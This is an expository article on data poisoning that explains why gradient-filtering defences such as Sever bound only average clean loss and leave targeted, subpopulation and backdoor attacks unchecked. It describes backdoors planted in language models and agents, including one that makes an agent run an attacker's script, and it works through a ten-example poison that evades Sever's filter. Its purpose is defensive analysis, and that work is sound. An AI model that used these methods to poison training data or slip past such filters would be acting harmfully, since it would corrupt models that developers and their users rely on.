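# Why average-loss robustness guarantees do not stop targeted and backdoor data poisoning

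## What is data poisoning, and what do attackers want from it?

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning model through its training data. The attacker adds, alters or removes training examples so that the trained model behaves as the attacker wants. In an evasion attack, by contrast, the attacker leaves training alone and alters an input to the finished model. The US standards institute, NIST (2025), dates the first known poisoning attack to 2006. That attack targeted software that generated signatures for detecting computer worms. Later attacks targeted spam filters, and then image classifiers and language models.

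Data poisoning is possible because developers take training data from people they do not know. *Dataset Security for Machine Learning* (Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues, 2020) describes two routes. An outsider can leave corrupted files on the web for a scraper to collect, or send them straight to a system that learns from its users. Microsoft's chatbot Tay picked up offensive statements by the second route (*Wild Patterns Reloaded*, 2022). For the first route, *SAGE* (2026) cites a finding that anyone who bought certain expired domains could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of the roughly 400 million captioned images it indexes.

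### How poison enters training

A model is a mathematical function with adjustable numbers, called parameters. Training sets them using a loss function, which assigns each example a number that grows as the model's answer gets worse. In linear regression, an example is a pair (x, y), the parameters form a vector w, and a common loss is ½(w·x − y)², half the squared gap between prediction and truth. The developer wants a low *clean loss*, which is the model's expected loss on uncorrupted data from the true distribution. *Sever* (Diakonikolas, Kamath and colleagues, 2019) writes it as f̄(w) = E[f(w)], where f is the loss on one random honest example. Nobody can compute that expectation exactly, so the training algorithm minimises the average loss over the examples at hand.

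It does so by following gradients. The gradient of the loss is the direction in parameter space in which the loss rises fastest. Stochastic gradient descent, the standard method, takes a small random batch of examples, averages their gradients and moves the parameters a short step the opposite way, then repeats. It typically settles near a point where the average gradient is almost zero. Suppose now that an attacker has slipped m examples in among n honest ones. A step that uses all the data becomes

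θ_new = θ_old − η/(n + m) · (sum of the n honest gradients + sum of the m poisoned gradients),

where θ stands for the parameters and η for the step size. Nothing in the formula separates the two sums. The poisoned examples make up only m/(n + m) of the terms, but an ordinary mean puts no limit on how far one very large term can drag it. Diakonikolas and Kane (2019), in *Recent Advances in Algorithmic High-Dimensional Robust Statistics*, make the same point about estimating the centre of a cloud of data: a single outlier can ruin the estimate.

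### How much the attacker may change

Any claim about robustness must specify a corruption budget, the number or fraction of training examples the attacker may add, remove or change. Theorists mostly use one of two models of this corruption.

In the *strong contamination model*, as Diakonikolas and Kane define it, n examples first come from the true distribution. The adversary inspects all of them, removes up to εn and puts arbitrary points in their place, for some ε below one half. The learner receives the resulting n points with no marks on them. *Huber's contamination model*, which goes back to the statistician Peter Huber in 1964, gives the adversary less. There the data come from a mixture

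P = (1 − ε)X + εN,

in which X is the true distribution and N is any noise distribution the adversary likes. The adversary has to settle on N without seeing the honest examples, and can only add points.

Diakonikolas and Kane show why the power to delete points matters. In their example, a quantity's mean depends on one rare value, which occurs with probability ε. An adversary who removes every instance of that value erases all the evidence about the mean. Proofs in the strong model also cover Huber's model, because the number of noise points in a large Huber sample stays close to εn. As *Robustly Learning a Gaussian* (2017) notes, a strong adversary with a budget barely above ε can therefore reproduce such a sample except with negligible probability. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove their theorems for the strong model, which they call "ε-contamination", but in their experiments the attacker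 only adds points.

More data does not solve this problem. If the centres of two bell curves lie a distance of order ε apart, the adversary can choose a noise distribution for each that makes the two mixtures identical. No algorithm can then tell which curve the clean data came from, however many samples it has. For this reason, *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) calls Huber's model "quite pessimistic". At best, a learner can achieve an error that shrinks with ε, and some algorithms provably do so for estimating means and for training models.

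Real budgets can be much smaller than the fractions in this theory. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) implanted hidden behaviour in language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters using 250 poisoned documents per model (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Those documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text, whereas Diakonikolas and colleagues report testing their defence at poisoning fractions of 1% and 10%. The harm a small budget can do depends on the attacker's goal.

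### Four aims

Jagielski, Severi and colleagues (2020), in *Subpopulation Data Poisoning Attacks*, describe an attack in terms of two distributions. The attacker wants the model to fail on the *target distribution* but keep working as before on the *collateral distribution*, usually so that nobody notices the attack.

An *availability attack* aims to make the model bad at everything, so its target distribution is the whole true distribution. Diakonikolas and colleagues ran such an attack on a spam filter trained on Enron emails. Without corruption, the filter misclassified 3% of messages. With 1% of the data corrupted, its error rose to between 13.4% and 20.5%, even when one of several conventional outlier detectors protected it. Users notice an increase that large, and NIST observes that ordinary performance metrics usually reveal availability attacks.

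*Targeted poisoning* aims at one or a few inputs that the attacker picks in advance. *Poison Frogs! Targeted Clean-Label Poisoning Attacks on Neural Networks* (Shafahi, Huang and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a retailer who wants a spam filter to block a competitor's email. The retailer cannot edit that email, and does not want to wreck the filter because that would alert its owner. Here the target distribution is that one email, and the collateral distribution is everything else.

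Shafahi and colleagues experimented with photographs of dogs and fish. They took a pretrained image network and retrained only its last layer to tell the two animals apart. The attack added a single image to the training data. To make it, they started with, say, a dog and adjusted its pixels until the network's internal representation of it nearly matched that of a chosen fish, with a penalty for visible changes. A human labeller still labels it "dog". Retraining then moves the boundary between the classes to put this image on the dog side, and the chosen fish ends up there too because its representation is so similar. The researchers repeated this 1,099 times, each with a different test image as the target, and succeeded every time. Test accuracy, originally 99.5%, fell by an average of 0.2 percentage points, or about two images.

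The set-up favored the attacker because the last layer had 2,048 trainable weights and only 1,801 training examples, including the poison, so it could fit every example. When Shafahi and colleagues trained all the layers of a network, they needed about 50 poisoned images per target and succeeded up to 60% of the time.

A *subpopulation attack* targets a group of similar natural inputs. Jagielski and colleagues define the group by a filter function that returns 1 for members and 0 for all other inputs. The target distribution is the true distribution restricted to members, and the collateral distribution is the true distribution restricted to non-members. Targeted poisoning is the special case where the filter selects a single input, and an availability attack is the case where it selects every input. The attacker does not need to know which members will appear later, because the damage carries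 over to new ones.

Jagielski and colleagues grouped images from CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, into 100 clusters by their internal representation in a neural network. They then added images from one cluster to the training data under a wrong label. Adding 126 images made the model misclassify 74% of one cluster, while its accuracy on other images stayed similar. A target group can also be demographic. On census data, where the task is to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year, another of their attacks cut accuracy from 91.4% to 76.7% for Black women who had graduated from high school.

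A *backdoor* is learned behaviour that appears only when an input carries a pattern chosen by the attacker, called the *trigger*. *BadNets* (Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg, 2017) made the idea widely known with a classifier for US road signs that reads a stop sign as a speed-limit sign whenever a particular sticker is on it. The target distribution is the true distribution with the trigger stamped onto every input. The collateral distribution is the entire true distribution, so the attacker also wants the clean loss to be low. *BadNets* makes this an explicit requirement, because the customer in its scenario tests the model on a private validation set and rejects it if accuracy falls short. *Provable Watermarking for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2025) expresses the backdoor objective as a low expected loss, as in ordinary training, but on triggered inputs that carry the attacker's label.

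In *BadNets* the attacker ran the whole training process, but an attacker can also plant a backdoor by corrupting only the data. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, altered 0.1% of the text on which they pretrained small language models, then used clean data to turn the models into command-line agents. The finished agents could download and run an attacker's script when a request mentioned a file path containing a certain company's name. A trigger like that can appear in the victim's own work without anyone planting it there, unlike the sticker on the stop sign.

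### How to measure an attack

Researchers report two numbers for a backdoor attack because it tries to cause errors on some inputs and none on others. Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test inputs that the model gets right. The other number is the *attack success rate*, which Khan and Abusaqer (2026) measured in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* by stamping the trigger onto test images and counting how often the model gave the attacker's answer. They left out images that truly belonged to the attacker's class, since a correct answer on those would have counted as a success even if the trigger had no effect.

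Their results show why both clean accuracy and attack success rate are necessary. They put a white 3×3-pixel square in the corner of 5% of the training images of handwritten digits and relabelled those images as zeros. A random forest, a classifier made of many decision trees, then scored 94.80% on clean images, compared with 94.75% without the attack, and the attack success rate was 100%. They also tried a crude availability attack, giving 20% of the training images random wrong labels instead, and the clean accuracy of a logistic regression model dropped by seven percentage points.

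Attack success rates from different papers are not always comparable. For targeted poisoning, the rate is the share of attacks that succeed, where each attack has its own target. *Are Targeted Data Poisoning Attacks as Effective as We Think?* (2025) argues that averaging over random targets hides how much some inputs resist attack. Souly and colleagues measured the share of triggered texts in which a language model switched from English to German. In their main results, Hu and colleagues gave the agent 32 attempts at each request and counted a success if any attempt contained the malicious command, which gives a higher rate than a single attempt would.

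For subpopulations Jagielski and colleagues use *target damage* and *collateral damage*. Target damage is the error rate of the poisoned model on the group, minus the error rate that a model trained without the poison has on the same group. Collateral damage is the same difference for inputs outside the group. If the group makes up a share p of all inputs, the two combine into the change that an overall score registers:

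rise in overall error = p × target damage + (1 − p) × collateral damage.

If an attack causes a target damage of 74 points to a group that makes up 1% of the data, and does no harm elsewhere, it adds 0.74 points to the overall error. Practical attacks do some harm elsewhere. On CIFAR-10, this collateral damage averaged 1.3 to 1.4 points over the five worst-hit groups, more than the target group itself would contribute.

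As p shrinks, the attack has less effect on the overall score. The CIFAR-10 test set has 10,000 images. If an attacker makes the model misclassify one image it used to get right and no other prediction changes, accuracy falls by 0.01 percentage points. For a model with 90% accuracy, random sampling of the test images alone gives the measured accuracy a standard error of 0.3 points, thirty times as much. A backdoor can leave clean accuracy unchanged while its attack success rate is 100%, because no image in the test set carries the trigger. Some defences certify individual predictions, but a guarantee about the clean loss is about an average, as test accuracy is, but over the whole distribution instead of 10,000 images.

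## What does a gradient-filtering guarantee promise?

*Gradient filtering* removes training examples whose loss gradients stand out, so that the average gradient of the remaining examples is close to the average on clean data. Sever, the defence that Diakonikolas and colleagues tested on the Enron emails, wraps such a filter around an ordinary training algorithm. Its guarantee is unusually general because it applies to any loss function whose gradients on clean data do not vary too much, including the losses of neural networks. The guarantee bounds the size of the clean loss's gradient at the parameters that Sever returns.

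### How Sever works

A small group of poisoned examples can pull the fitted parameters a long way only if its gradients are large and point in roughly the same direction. Large gradients that point in different directions cancel out. The filter therefore searches for a direction in which the gradients spread unusually widely. Starting with the whole training set, Sever repeats these steps:

1. Train a model on the current examples in the usual way, and call its parameters w.
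2. Compute the gradient of each example's loss at w.
3. Subtract the average gradient from each of them, and stack the results into a matrix with one row per example.
4. Find the matrix's top singular vector v, which is the direction along which these centred gradients vary most.
5. Give example i the score τᵢ = ((∇fᵢ(w) − average gradient) · v)², its squared distance from the average along v.
6. If the average score is below a threshold, stop and return w. Otherwise pick a random number T between zero and the highest score, remove every example that scores T or more, and go back to step 1.

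In linear regression, the gradient for an example (x, y) is x(w·x − y), which is the example's features multiplied by the model's error on it. An example scores highly if the model gets it badly wrong and its features line up with v.

The threshold depends on σ², an upper bound on the variance of honest gradients in any one direction. Because the cut-off T is random, an example's chance of removal is proportional to its score, and a group of examples loses members in proportion to its total score. Diakonikolas and colleagues prove that when the average score exceeds 12σ², the poisoned examples hold at least half of the total. On average, each round then removes at least as many poisoned examples as honest ones. (Their printed pseudocode compares the sum of the scores with a multiple of σ. This looks like a slip, since the argument only works if the average score is compared with a multiple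 of σ².)

A simpler filter that removes the longest gradients works badly when there are many parameters. If clean gradients have variance σ² in each of d directions, their typical length is about σ√d. An attacker can give every poisoned gradient that length, so that none stands out, and point them all the same way. A poisoned fraction ε then shifts the average gradient by εσ√d. With ε = 1% and d = 5,116, the number of features in the Enron data, the shift is 0.72σ. Sever limits the shift to the order of σ√ε, or 0.1σ, for any d.

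### The theorem

The theorem uses the idea of an approximate critical point. Let H be the set of permitted parameters. A point w in H is a γ-approximate critical point of a function f if

v · ∇f(w) ≥ −γ

for every direction v (a vector of length one) in which a small step from w stays inside H. In other words, no small permitted step lowers f at a rate faster than γ. If there are no constraints on the parameters, this just means that the gradient has length at most γ. The theorem assumes that the base training algorithm always finds such a point for the average loss on whatever examples it receives, which is roughly what stochastic gradient descent does.

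It also makes two assumptions about the data. Among the n training examples there must be a set of at least (1 − ε)n good ones, and a number σ, such that at every w in H

- the good gradients have variance at most σ² in every direction (their covariance matrix is at most σ²I), and
- the average good gradient ∇f̂(w) is close to the gradient of the clean loss: ‖∇f̂(w) − ∇f̄(w)‖ ≤ σ√ε.

Then, with probability at least 9/10, Sever returns a (γ + O(σ√ε))-approximate critical point of the clean loss f̄. The constant factor in the O term does not depend on the number of parameters.

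These assumptions are demanding because they must hold at every w. In linear regression, for example, honest gradients vary more as w moves away from the best parameters w*, because the model's errors grow. Diakonikolas and colleagues handle this with a version of the theorem in which σ increases with the distance between w and w*.

The probability of 9/10 comes from counting the filter's mistakes, meaning poisoned examples still in the data plus good examples removed. This count is at most εn at the start and on average does not rise from round to round, so with probability at least 9/10 it never exceeds 10εn. Even a run that counts as a success may therefore remove up to 10εn good examples, which is a tenth of the data if ε is 1%. The proof also assumes that at least two-thirds of the examples remain throughout. Since the filter may remove up to 11εn examples in total, the argument as written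 covers ε up to about 3%.

### Where σ√ε comes from

Suppose that a fraction α of the examples are poisoned, and that along some direction their gradients all exceed the honest average by the same offset G. They shift the overall average by αG. They also add α(1 − α)G² to the variance in that direction, which is about αG² when α is small. Sever stops once the variance is below a threshold of order σ². Leaving out constant factors, the poisoned examples can therefore stay in the data as long as

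αG² ≤ σ², or equivalently G ≤ σ/√α,

and at that limit they shift the average gradient by

αG = σ√α.

With 10 poisoned examples in 100,000, α is 0.0001. If the standard deviation of honest gradients, σ, is 1, each of the ten poisoned gradients can be offset by up to 100 while the average gradient moves by only 0.01. As the table shows, each poisoned example can be more extreme when there are fewer of them.

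| Poisoned examples in 100,000 | Largest offset of each (σ = 1) | Shift of the average gradient |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.01 |
| 100 | 32 | 0.03 |
| 1,000 | 10 | 0.1 |
| 10,000 | 3.2 | 0.3 |

The constants in the proof allow a stronger attack than this. The threshold is 12σ², and variation among clean examples accounts for σ² of it, so ten poisoned examples could each have an offset of about 330 and together shift the average by 0.033.

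Attackers gain nothing by varying the offsets. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, a fraction α of the examples can move the average by at most √α times the square root of the total variance, and they reach that maximum only if they all share one offset. The same inequality limits the damage from missing honest examples, whether the attacker or the filter removed them. When Sever stops, the average gradient of the remaining examples is therefore within O(σ√ε) of the clean gradient. The training algorithm has just converged to a point where this average is nearly zero, so the clean gradient must also be small.

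No other method could do better under the same assumption about variance. *Optimal Rates for Robust Stochastic Convex Optimization* (Gao, Lowy and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a quantity that is usually zero. With probability ε it equals σ/√ε or −σ/√ε, each equally often, so its mean is zero and its variance is σ². An attacker who replaces all the negative values with positive ones changes only about ε/2 of the data. The result looks exactly like honest data from a distribution with mean σ√ε and variance slightly below σ². No algorithm can tell which of the two means is correct, even with unlimited data. Diakonikolas and colleagues would prefer an error closer to ε than to √ε, but the known algorithms that achieve this need either stronger assumptions, such as normally distributed data, or a very large amount of computation.

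### From a small gradient to a small loss

For neural networks, the theorem bounds only the gradient of the clean loss. A small gradient does not guarantee a low loss, because the loss surface can be almost flat at a point where the loss is high.

For convex losses, which have no such traps, Diakonikolas and colleagues derive a bound on the loss itself. If H is convex and has radius r, then

f̄(w) − f̄(w*) = O((σ√ε + γ)r).

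This is because a convex function never falls more steeply along a straight line than it does at the start, so the loss can drop between w and w* by at most the slope at w times the distance.

The bound is better for a ξ-strongly convex loss, one whose slope changes by at least ξ for every unit of distance. Then

f̄(w) − f̄(w*) = O((εσ² + γ²)/ξ),

and the parameters are close to the best ones as well, at a distance of O((σ√ε + γ)/ξ). The loss bound is now proportional to ε instead of √ε, because a small slope limits both how far away w* can be and how much the loss can fall on the way.

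*Generalized Resilience and Robust Statistics* (Zhu, Jiao and Steinhardt, 2020) gives explicit constants for an ideal estimator with unlimited data. Under the variance assumption, its result for strongly convex losses bounds the excess loss by 24εσ²/ξ. With 10 poisoned examples in 100,000 and σ = ξ = 1, the bound is 0.0024.

The guarantees can be weaker for particular models. Logistic regression and support vector machines, two common ways of fitting a linear classifier, place no natural limit on the size of the parameters. For a support vector machine, Diakonikolas and colleagues limit the parameters to a radius of ε^(−1/4), and the excess loss becomes O(ε^(1/4)). At ε = 0.0001, ε^(1/4) is 0.1, whereas √ε is 0.01. For linear regression, they bound the distance between the fitted and true parameters by O(√ε), but the proof requires a sample of order d⁵/ε². For one of their experiments, with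 410 features and 10% corruption, that would be about 10¹⁵ examples, and they had 3,084. A sample that large is sufficient and probably far from necessary, but the theorem does not cover the good results in that experiment.

### Correcting the gradient at every step

Sever filters the data after each complete training run. In *Robust Estimation via Robust Gradient Estimation*, Prasad, Suggala and colleagues (2018) instead replace the average gradient at every training step with a robust estimate. The gradient of the clean loss is the mean of a distribution, so any good method for estimating a mean from corrupted data can provide this estimate.

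Their estimator discards gross outliers and then divides the parameter space into two halves, one containing the directions in which the gradients vary most. In the calmer half it takes the ordinary average, because poisoned examples that shifted the average much would also have raised the variance there. In the other half it repeats the procedure until a single direction is left. Prasad and colleagues assume a smooth, strongly convex clean loss and Huber's contamination model. They prove that after t steps the parameters θᵗ satisfy

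‖θᵗ − θ*‖ ≤ κᵗ‖θ⁰ − θ*‖ + β/(1 − κ),

where κ is a number below one, θ⁰ is the starting point, θ* is the best setting and β is the part of the error in the estimated gradient that remains even at θ*. The effect of the starting point dies away and the effect of β stays. With plenty of data, the final error is of order √(ε log p), where p is the number of parameters. Diakonikolas and colleagues describe a similar step-by-step method in an appendix, using a different mean estimator that avoids the log p.

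University of Washington's *Lecture 17* (2025) compares robust gradient descent with Sever. Robust gradient descent is slow because it must process the whole dataset at every step. Sever usually needs only a few refits in practice, although the known upper bound on their number grows with the number of dimensions, and the lecture lists proving a much smaller bound as an open problem. But robust gradient descent makes a weaker assumption, because it allows the set of good examples to differ between parameter settings, whereas Sever needs one set that is good at all of them.

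Prasad and colleagues tested their method with the same kind of measure that their theorem bounds. In simulated regressions with 10% contamination, they measured the distance between the estimated and true parameters. In simulated classification tasks, they measured the error rate on clean test data. They also reconstructed photographs of faces, each partly hidden by ten square blocks. The method's average pixel error was 0.09, compared with 0.21 for ordinary least squares and 0.05 for the best reconstruction possible with their set of basis images.

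### Sever's own experiments

Diakonikolas and colleagues simplified the filter for their experiments. They removed a fixed share of the highest-scoring examples in each of a fixed number of rounds, instead of drawing a random cut-off and checking a threshold. The theorem does not cover this version, so the experiments test the idea more than the guarantee.

The spam filter was a support vector machine with 4,137 training emails and 1,035 test emails. With 1% corruption, the error rose above 13% under each of the conventional detectors, but Sever kept it to at most 7.34% across all the attacks tested. With 3% corruption, Sever's worst error was 13.53%. This happened because a support vector machine's loss is exactly zero on examples that it classifies correctly with a comfortable margin. After the first fit, some poisoned emails were in that group, so they had zero gradient and the filter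 could not detect them. Once the filter had removed other poisoned emails, the refitted model misclassified these undetected ones and their scores rose. Six of 48 attacks exploited this, and a third round of filtering reduced the error to 7.4% or less on all six.

The second dataset came from drug design, where the model predicts how strongly a compound acts on a protein. The attack was designed to drive all the weights of a linear regression to zero, so that it would predict the same value for every compound. With 10% corruption, Sever's mean squared error on test data was 1.42, against 1.23 without corruption and between 1.51 and 2.33 for the other defences. Most of those defences did worse than no defence. The poisoned points looked ordinary by their criteria, so they mostly removed clean points, which gave the poisoned points more influence.

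These are substantial improvements against availability attacks. But every figure is an overall test error, which a single wrongly blocked email would hardly change, and every attack was designed to raise that error. Jagielski and colleagues later tested Sever against subpopulation attacks.

### Certified bounds and the best possible rates

Other theoretical work sharpens the bound, but the bound is still on average loss. In *Certified Defenses for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2017), Steinhardt, Koh and Liang analysed linear classifiers that use an outlier detector. Given a particular learner and dataset, their method either certifies a bound on the average loss or produces an attack that defeats the learner. This is more concrete than a theorem with hidden constants because the user gets a number for their own data. However, Diakonikolas and colleagues note that this outlier detector breaks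 down in high dimensions. Koh, Steinhardt and Liang later found attacks that evade several common detectors, and the spam experiment uses those attacks.

Gao and colleagues worked out the best guarantee that any algorithm can offer for convex losses under the variance assumption. If D is the diameter of the permitted parameter set, they achieve an expected excess loss of order

Dσ√ε + Dσ√(d/n),

up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can improve on it by more than such factors. Only the √ε term is due to corruption. The other is ordinary sampling error, which would be there with clean data too.

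Their algorithm is a form of robust gradient descent that evaluates gradients only at the points of a fine grid. This lets them require only the average loss to be smooth, whereas Sever requires every example's loss to be smooth. Their algorithm also needs less data, on the order of d/ε examples. Sever's paper gives a sample size sufficient for its two assumptions to hold, but Gao and colleagues found an error in the proof, and the corrected figure is larger.

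That requirement matters for small poisoning budgets, because the sample size n exceeds d/ε only if the number of parameters d is smaller than εn, the number of examples the attacker may corrupt. With 10 poisoned examples in 100,000 and a model with 1,000 parameters, the corruption term is 0.01Dσ and the sampling term is 0.1Dσ, so the poison accounts for only a small part of the error the bound allows. Sever has the same problem if honest gradients vary equally in all directions. The average of 100,000 honest gradients would differ from the true gradient by about 0.1σ, so the theorem's second assumption would fail at ε = 0.0001. It could hold with ε set to about 1%, but the guarantee would then be ten times looser. Diakonikolas and colleagues note that in practice gradients often vary mainly in a few directions, which makes the sampling error smaller than calculated here.

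### What lies outside the theorem

Sever can satisfy its guarantee in all of the following situations.

- **The poisoned examples are still in the data.** If ten poisoned examples in 100,000 have an offset of 50 when σ = 1, they add only 0.25 to the variance. Sever can stop after the first fit without removing any of them. Zhu and colleagues show that the argument never requires their removal. It is enough to end up with a dataset that differs from the clean distribution by a share of order ε, has bounded gradient variance and has a small average gradient at the chosen parameters.
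- **The parameters are far from the ones that clean data would have produced.** Only strong convexity rules this out. A neural network's clean loss can have many approximate critical points, and poison may decide which of them training reaches. Even a convex loss can be flat in some directions. If a certain word appears in no honest email, the clean loss of a linear spam filter is the same whatever weight the filter gives that word.
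- **The model is wrong about a particular input.** The theorem concerns only f̄, in which one rare input counts for almost nothing.

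## How far can one prediction move while the average loss stays within its bound?

A bound on the clean loss limits the total harm across all inputs, but an attacker can concentrate that harm on one input. How far the prediction for that input can move depends on how rare the input is and how closely the model's predictions for different inputs are linked.

### Who chooses first

Write A(S′) for the model that a learner produces from a corrupted dataset S′. Let ℓ be the loss, which in classification can simply be 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. An average-loss guarantee bounds

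sup over S′ of E over (x, y) of ℓ(A(S′), (x, y)).

Here "sup" is the worst case over every dataset the corruption budget permits, and E is the average over the true distribution. Because the sup comes before E, the attacker chooses one dataset S′ before the test inputs are drawn at random.

In targeted poisoning the attacker sees the test input first and then corrupts the data. Protection against that requires a bound on

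E over (x, y) of sup over S′ of ℓ(A(S′), (x, y)).

In *Learning and certification under instance-targeted poisoning*, Gao, Karbasi and Mahmoody (2021) define the targeted poisoning risk, which for classification is the share of test inputs that an attacker could make the model get wrong if they could use their whole budget on each one.

The targeted risk is never smaller than the average-case quantity. For any corrupted dataset S′, the loss on each input is at most the loss under the worst dataset for that input. Averaging over inputs preserves this inequality for every S′, including the most harmful one. The two quantities are equal only if a single dataset is about as bad as possible for every input.

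Much of the theory of learning from corrupted data concerns average loss. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2022) note in *Robustly-reliable learners under poisoning attacks* that the classic malicious noise model from 1985 covers only attackers who want to raise the overall error rate.

A subpopulation attacker also chooses S′ before the test inputs arrive, but targets only one group. If the overall error is at most η and the group is a share p of all inputs, the error within the group is at most η/p. With η = 0.1%, the error is at most 1% within a group that makes up 10% of inputs, but the model can be wrong on every input in a group that makes up 0.1%.

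For a backdoor, the relevant quantity is

sup over S′ of the probability that A(S′) answers t on T(x),

where T stamps the trigger onto a random input x and t is the attacker's answer. The attacker again moves first, but the average now runs over triggered inputs. If such inputs never occur in clean data, they contribute nothing to the clean loss, and a bound on the clean loss does not restrict this probability at all.

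### A learner that is accurate on average and safe nowhere

Suppose inputs fall into 1,000 equally common groups. The training set has 101 examples from each group, and all the examples in a group have the same correct label. The learner gives every input the majority label of its group, so without an attack it is always right.

An attacker now flips 51 labels in one group. That group has 51 wrong labels and 50 right ones, so the learner mislabels it but still labels the other 999 groups correctly. Changing 51 of the 101,000 labels, or 0.05%, has raised the average error from zero to 0.1%. No other use of 51 flips does more damage, because fewer than 51 flips in a group don't change the learner's prediction.

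With the same budget, the targeted risk is 100%, because an attacker can change the prediction on any chosen input with 51 flips in that input's group. A user therefore cannot rely on the prediction for any particular input. However, each target needs its own poisoned dataset, and each resulting model is still right 99.9% of the time.

This learner is robust by the measure of average error, which is never more than about twice the fraction of labels that the attacker flips. For a fixed number of flips, adding groups makes the increase in average error even smaller. With a million groups of 101 examples, 51 flips raise the average error by only 0.0001%, but the targeted risk is still 100%. So an average error, however small, does not by itself imply any limit on the targeted risk.

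The gap can also disappear. Suppose all 1,000 groups have the same correct label, and the learner ignores the groups and gives every input the majority label of the whole dataset. An attacker then needs 50,501 flips to change any prediction, and those flips change all of them, so both quantities jump from zero to 100% together. This learner is much harder to attack because every example affects every prediction, but it would be useless if the groups had different labels.

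The two learners differ in how freely their predictions can vary from one input to another. The VC dimension d, a standard measure of this freedom, is the largest number of inputs that a class of classifiers can label in every possible way. It is 1,000 for the learner that uses the groups. If the attacker can replace a fraction η of the data and some classifier in the class is perfect, the lowest achievable targeted risk is of order dη, as Hanneke, Karbasi and colleagues (2022) prove in *On Optimal Learning Under Targeted Data Poisoning*. If no classifier in the class is perfect, the excess over the best classifier's error is about √(dη), according to *Agnostic Learning under Targeted Poisoning* by Chornomaz, Koren and colleagues (2025).

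### How much room a bound on squared loss leaves

For linear regression, the largest possible change in a prediction has an exact formula. Take the loss ½(w·x − y)², let w* be the best parameters on clean data, and let δ = w − w* be the error in the fitted parameters. Let Σ = E[xxᵀ] be the matrix of second moments of the clean inputs. For a direction u of length one, uᵀΣu is the average squared size of the inputs along u. If the inputs have mean zero, this is their variance in that direction. Expanding the square gives

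f̄(w) − f̄(w*) = ½ δᵀΣδ and ∇f̄(w) = Σδ.

The prediction at x changes by δ·x. Suppose that the excess loss is at most η. Writing δ·x as (Σ^½ δ)·(Σ^−½ x) and applying the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|δ·x| ≤ √(δᵀΣδ) · √(xᵀΣ⁻¹x) ≤ √(2η · xᵀΣ⁻¹x).

The change reaches this limit when δ is a suitable multiple of Σ⁻¹x, so the excess loss alone implies no tighter bound. If the guarantee instead limits the length of the clean gradient to g, then δ·x = (Σδ)·(Σ⁻¹x), and

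|δ·x| ≤ g‖Σ⁻¹x‖.

This limit is attainable too. Apart from a factor for sample size, xᵀΣ⁻¹x is the *leverage* of x, which is large when x points in a direction in which clean inputs are usually close to zero.

The table gives the largest change for an input of length one that points along a principal axis of the data (an eigenvector of Σ). The gradient bound of 0.01 comes from the previous section, for 10 poisoned examples in 100,000, with σ = 1 and constants left out.

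| Average squared size of clean inputs along x | Largest change if excess loss ≤ 0.005 | Largest change if gradient ≤ 0.01 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.01 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.0001 | 10 | 100 |

The gradient bound is stricter than the loss bound in common directions and looser in rare ones. In the last row, moving a prediction by 100 raises the clean loss by ½ × 0.0001 × 100² = 0.5, but the slope of that loss is only 0.01.

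Ordinary inputs can have high leverage. The average of xᵀΣ⁻¹x over clean inputs is the trace of Σ⁻¹Σ, which equals d, the number of parameters. An attacker who must choose one δ for all inputs can achieve an average squared change of at most 2η. With the same limit on excess loss, an attacker who can choose a different δ for each input can therefore achieve 2ηd. For η = 0.005 and 5,116 features, as many as in the Enron data, this raises the root-mean-square change from 0.1 to 7.2.

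The 1,000 groups fit this pattern. If each group has its own feature, equal to 1 for its members and 0 for everyone else, then every diagonal entry of Σ is 0.001. Every input therefore has a leverage of 1,000, which matches the targeted risk of 1,000 times the average error.

### An attack that uses the room

These formulas show how far one prediction can move while the average loss stays within its bound. They do not show that an attacker with a small budget can move it that far, although in linear regression an attacker can sometimes do so with ten examples.

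Suppose a feature equals 1 when an input contains a certain rare word and 0 otherwise, and the word appears in one input out of 10,000. The feature's average square is then 0.0001. Suppose also that it is unrelated to the other features, each of which has an average square of 1, and that the label noise has variance 1. Among 100,000 honest examples, about ten contain the word. The attacker adds ten more that contain only this word, each labeled 20 units above the clean model's prediction.

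For this word, the training data now contain ten clean examples that fit the old weight and ten poisoned ones that fit a weight 20 units higher. Ordinary least squares chooses a weight halfway between the two, so the prediction for any input containing the word moves by about 10. The clean loss rises by ½ × 0.0001 × 10² = 0.005, a 1% increase over the 0.5 caused by noise alone.

Sever would leave all ten examples in the data. At the fitted parameters, each has a gradient of length 10 along the word's direction, which adds 0.0001 × 10² = 0.01 to the variance in that direction. Gradients from clean examples have a variance of about 1 in each ordinary direction, so the top singular vector points elsewhere, and the average score is far below the threshold of 12σ². The guarantee also holds, because the clean gradient has a length of 0.0001 × 10 = 0.001, which is a tenth of the permitted σ√ε =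 0.01 (again leaving out constants).

### When an average bound does protect an input

The same formulas can prove that a prediction is safe. Suppose a linear classifier predicts the sign of the score w·x. If the score's distance from zero is greater than the largest change the bound permits, no attack within the budget can flip the prediction.

This covers many inputs only if their leverage is low, which strong convexity ensures. For squared loss, ξ-strong convexity means that the squared component of the clean inputs along every direction averages at least ξ. The leverage of x is then at most ‖x‖²/ξ, and its score can change by at most ‖x‖√(2η/ξ).

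The bound on excess loss from Zhu and colleagues is 0.0024 for 10 poisoned examples in 100,000 when σ = ξ = 1. The fitted parameters are then within √0.0048 ≈ 0.07 of w*, so the score for an input of length 3 can change by at most 0.21. A clean score of 0.5 therefore stays positive under every corruption within the budget, even if the attacker knows the input in advance, but the bound does not guarantee this for a clean score of 0.1.

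A user can make this check without knowing the clean score. The limit on the change applies in both directions, so a fitted score of 0.5 implies a positive clean score. The fitted model then agrees with the best clean model about the input, though the best clean model may be wrong. The numbers apply only to the ideal estimator behind the 0.0024 bound, not to Sever, whose constants are unknown.

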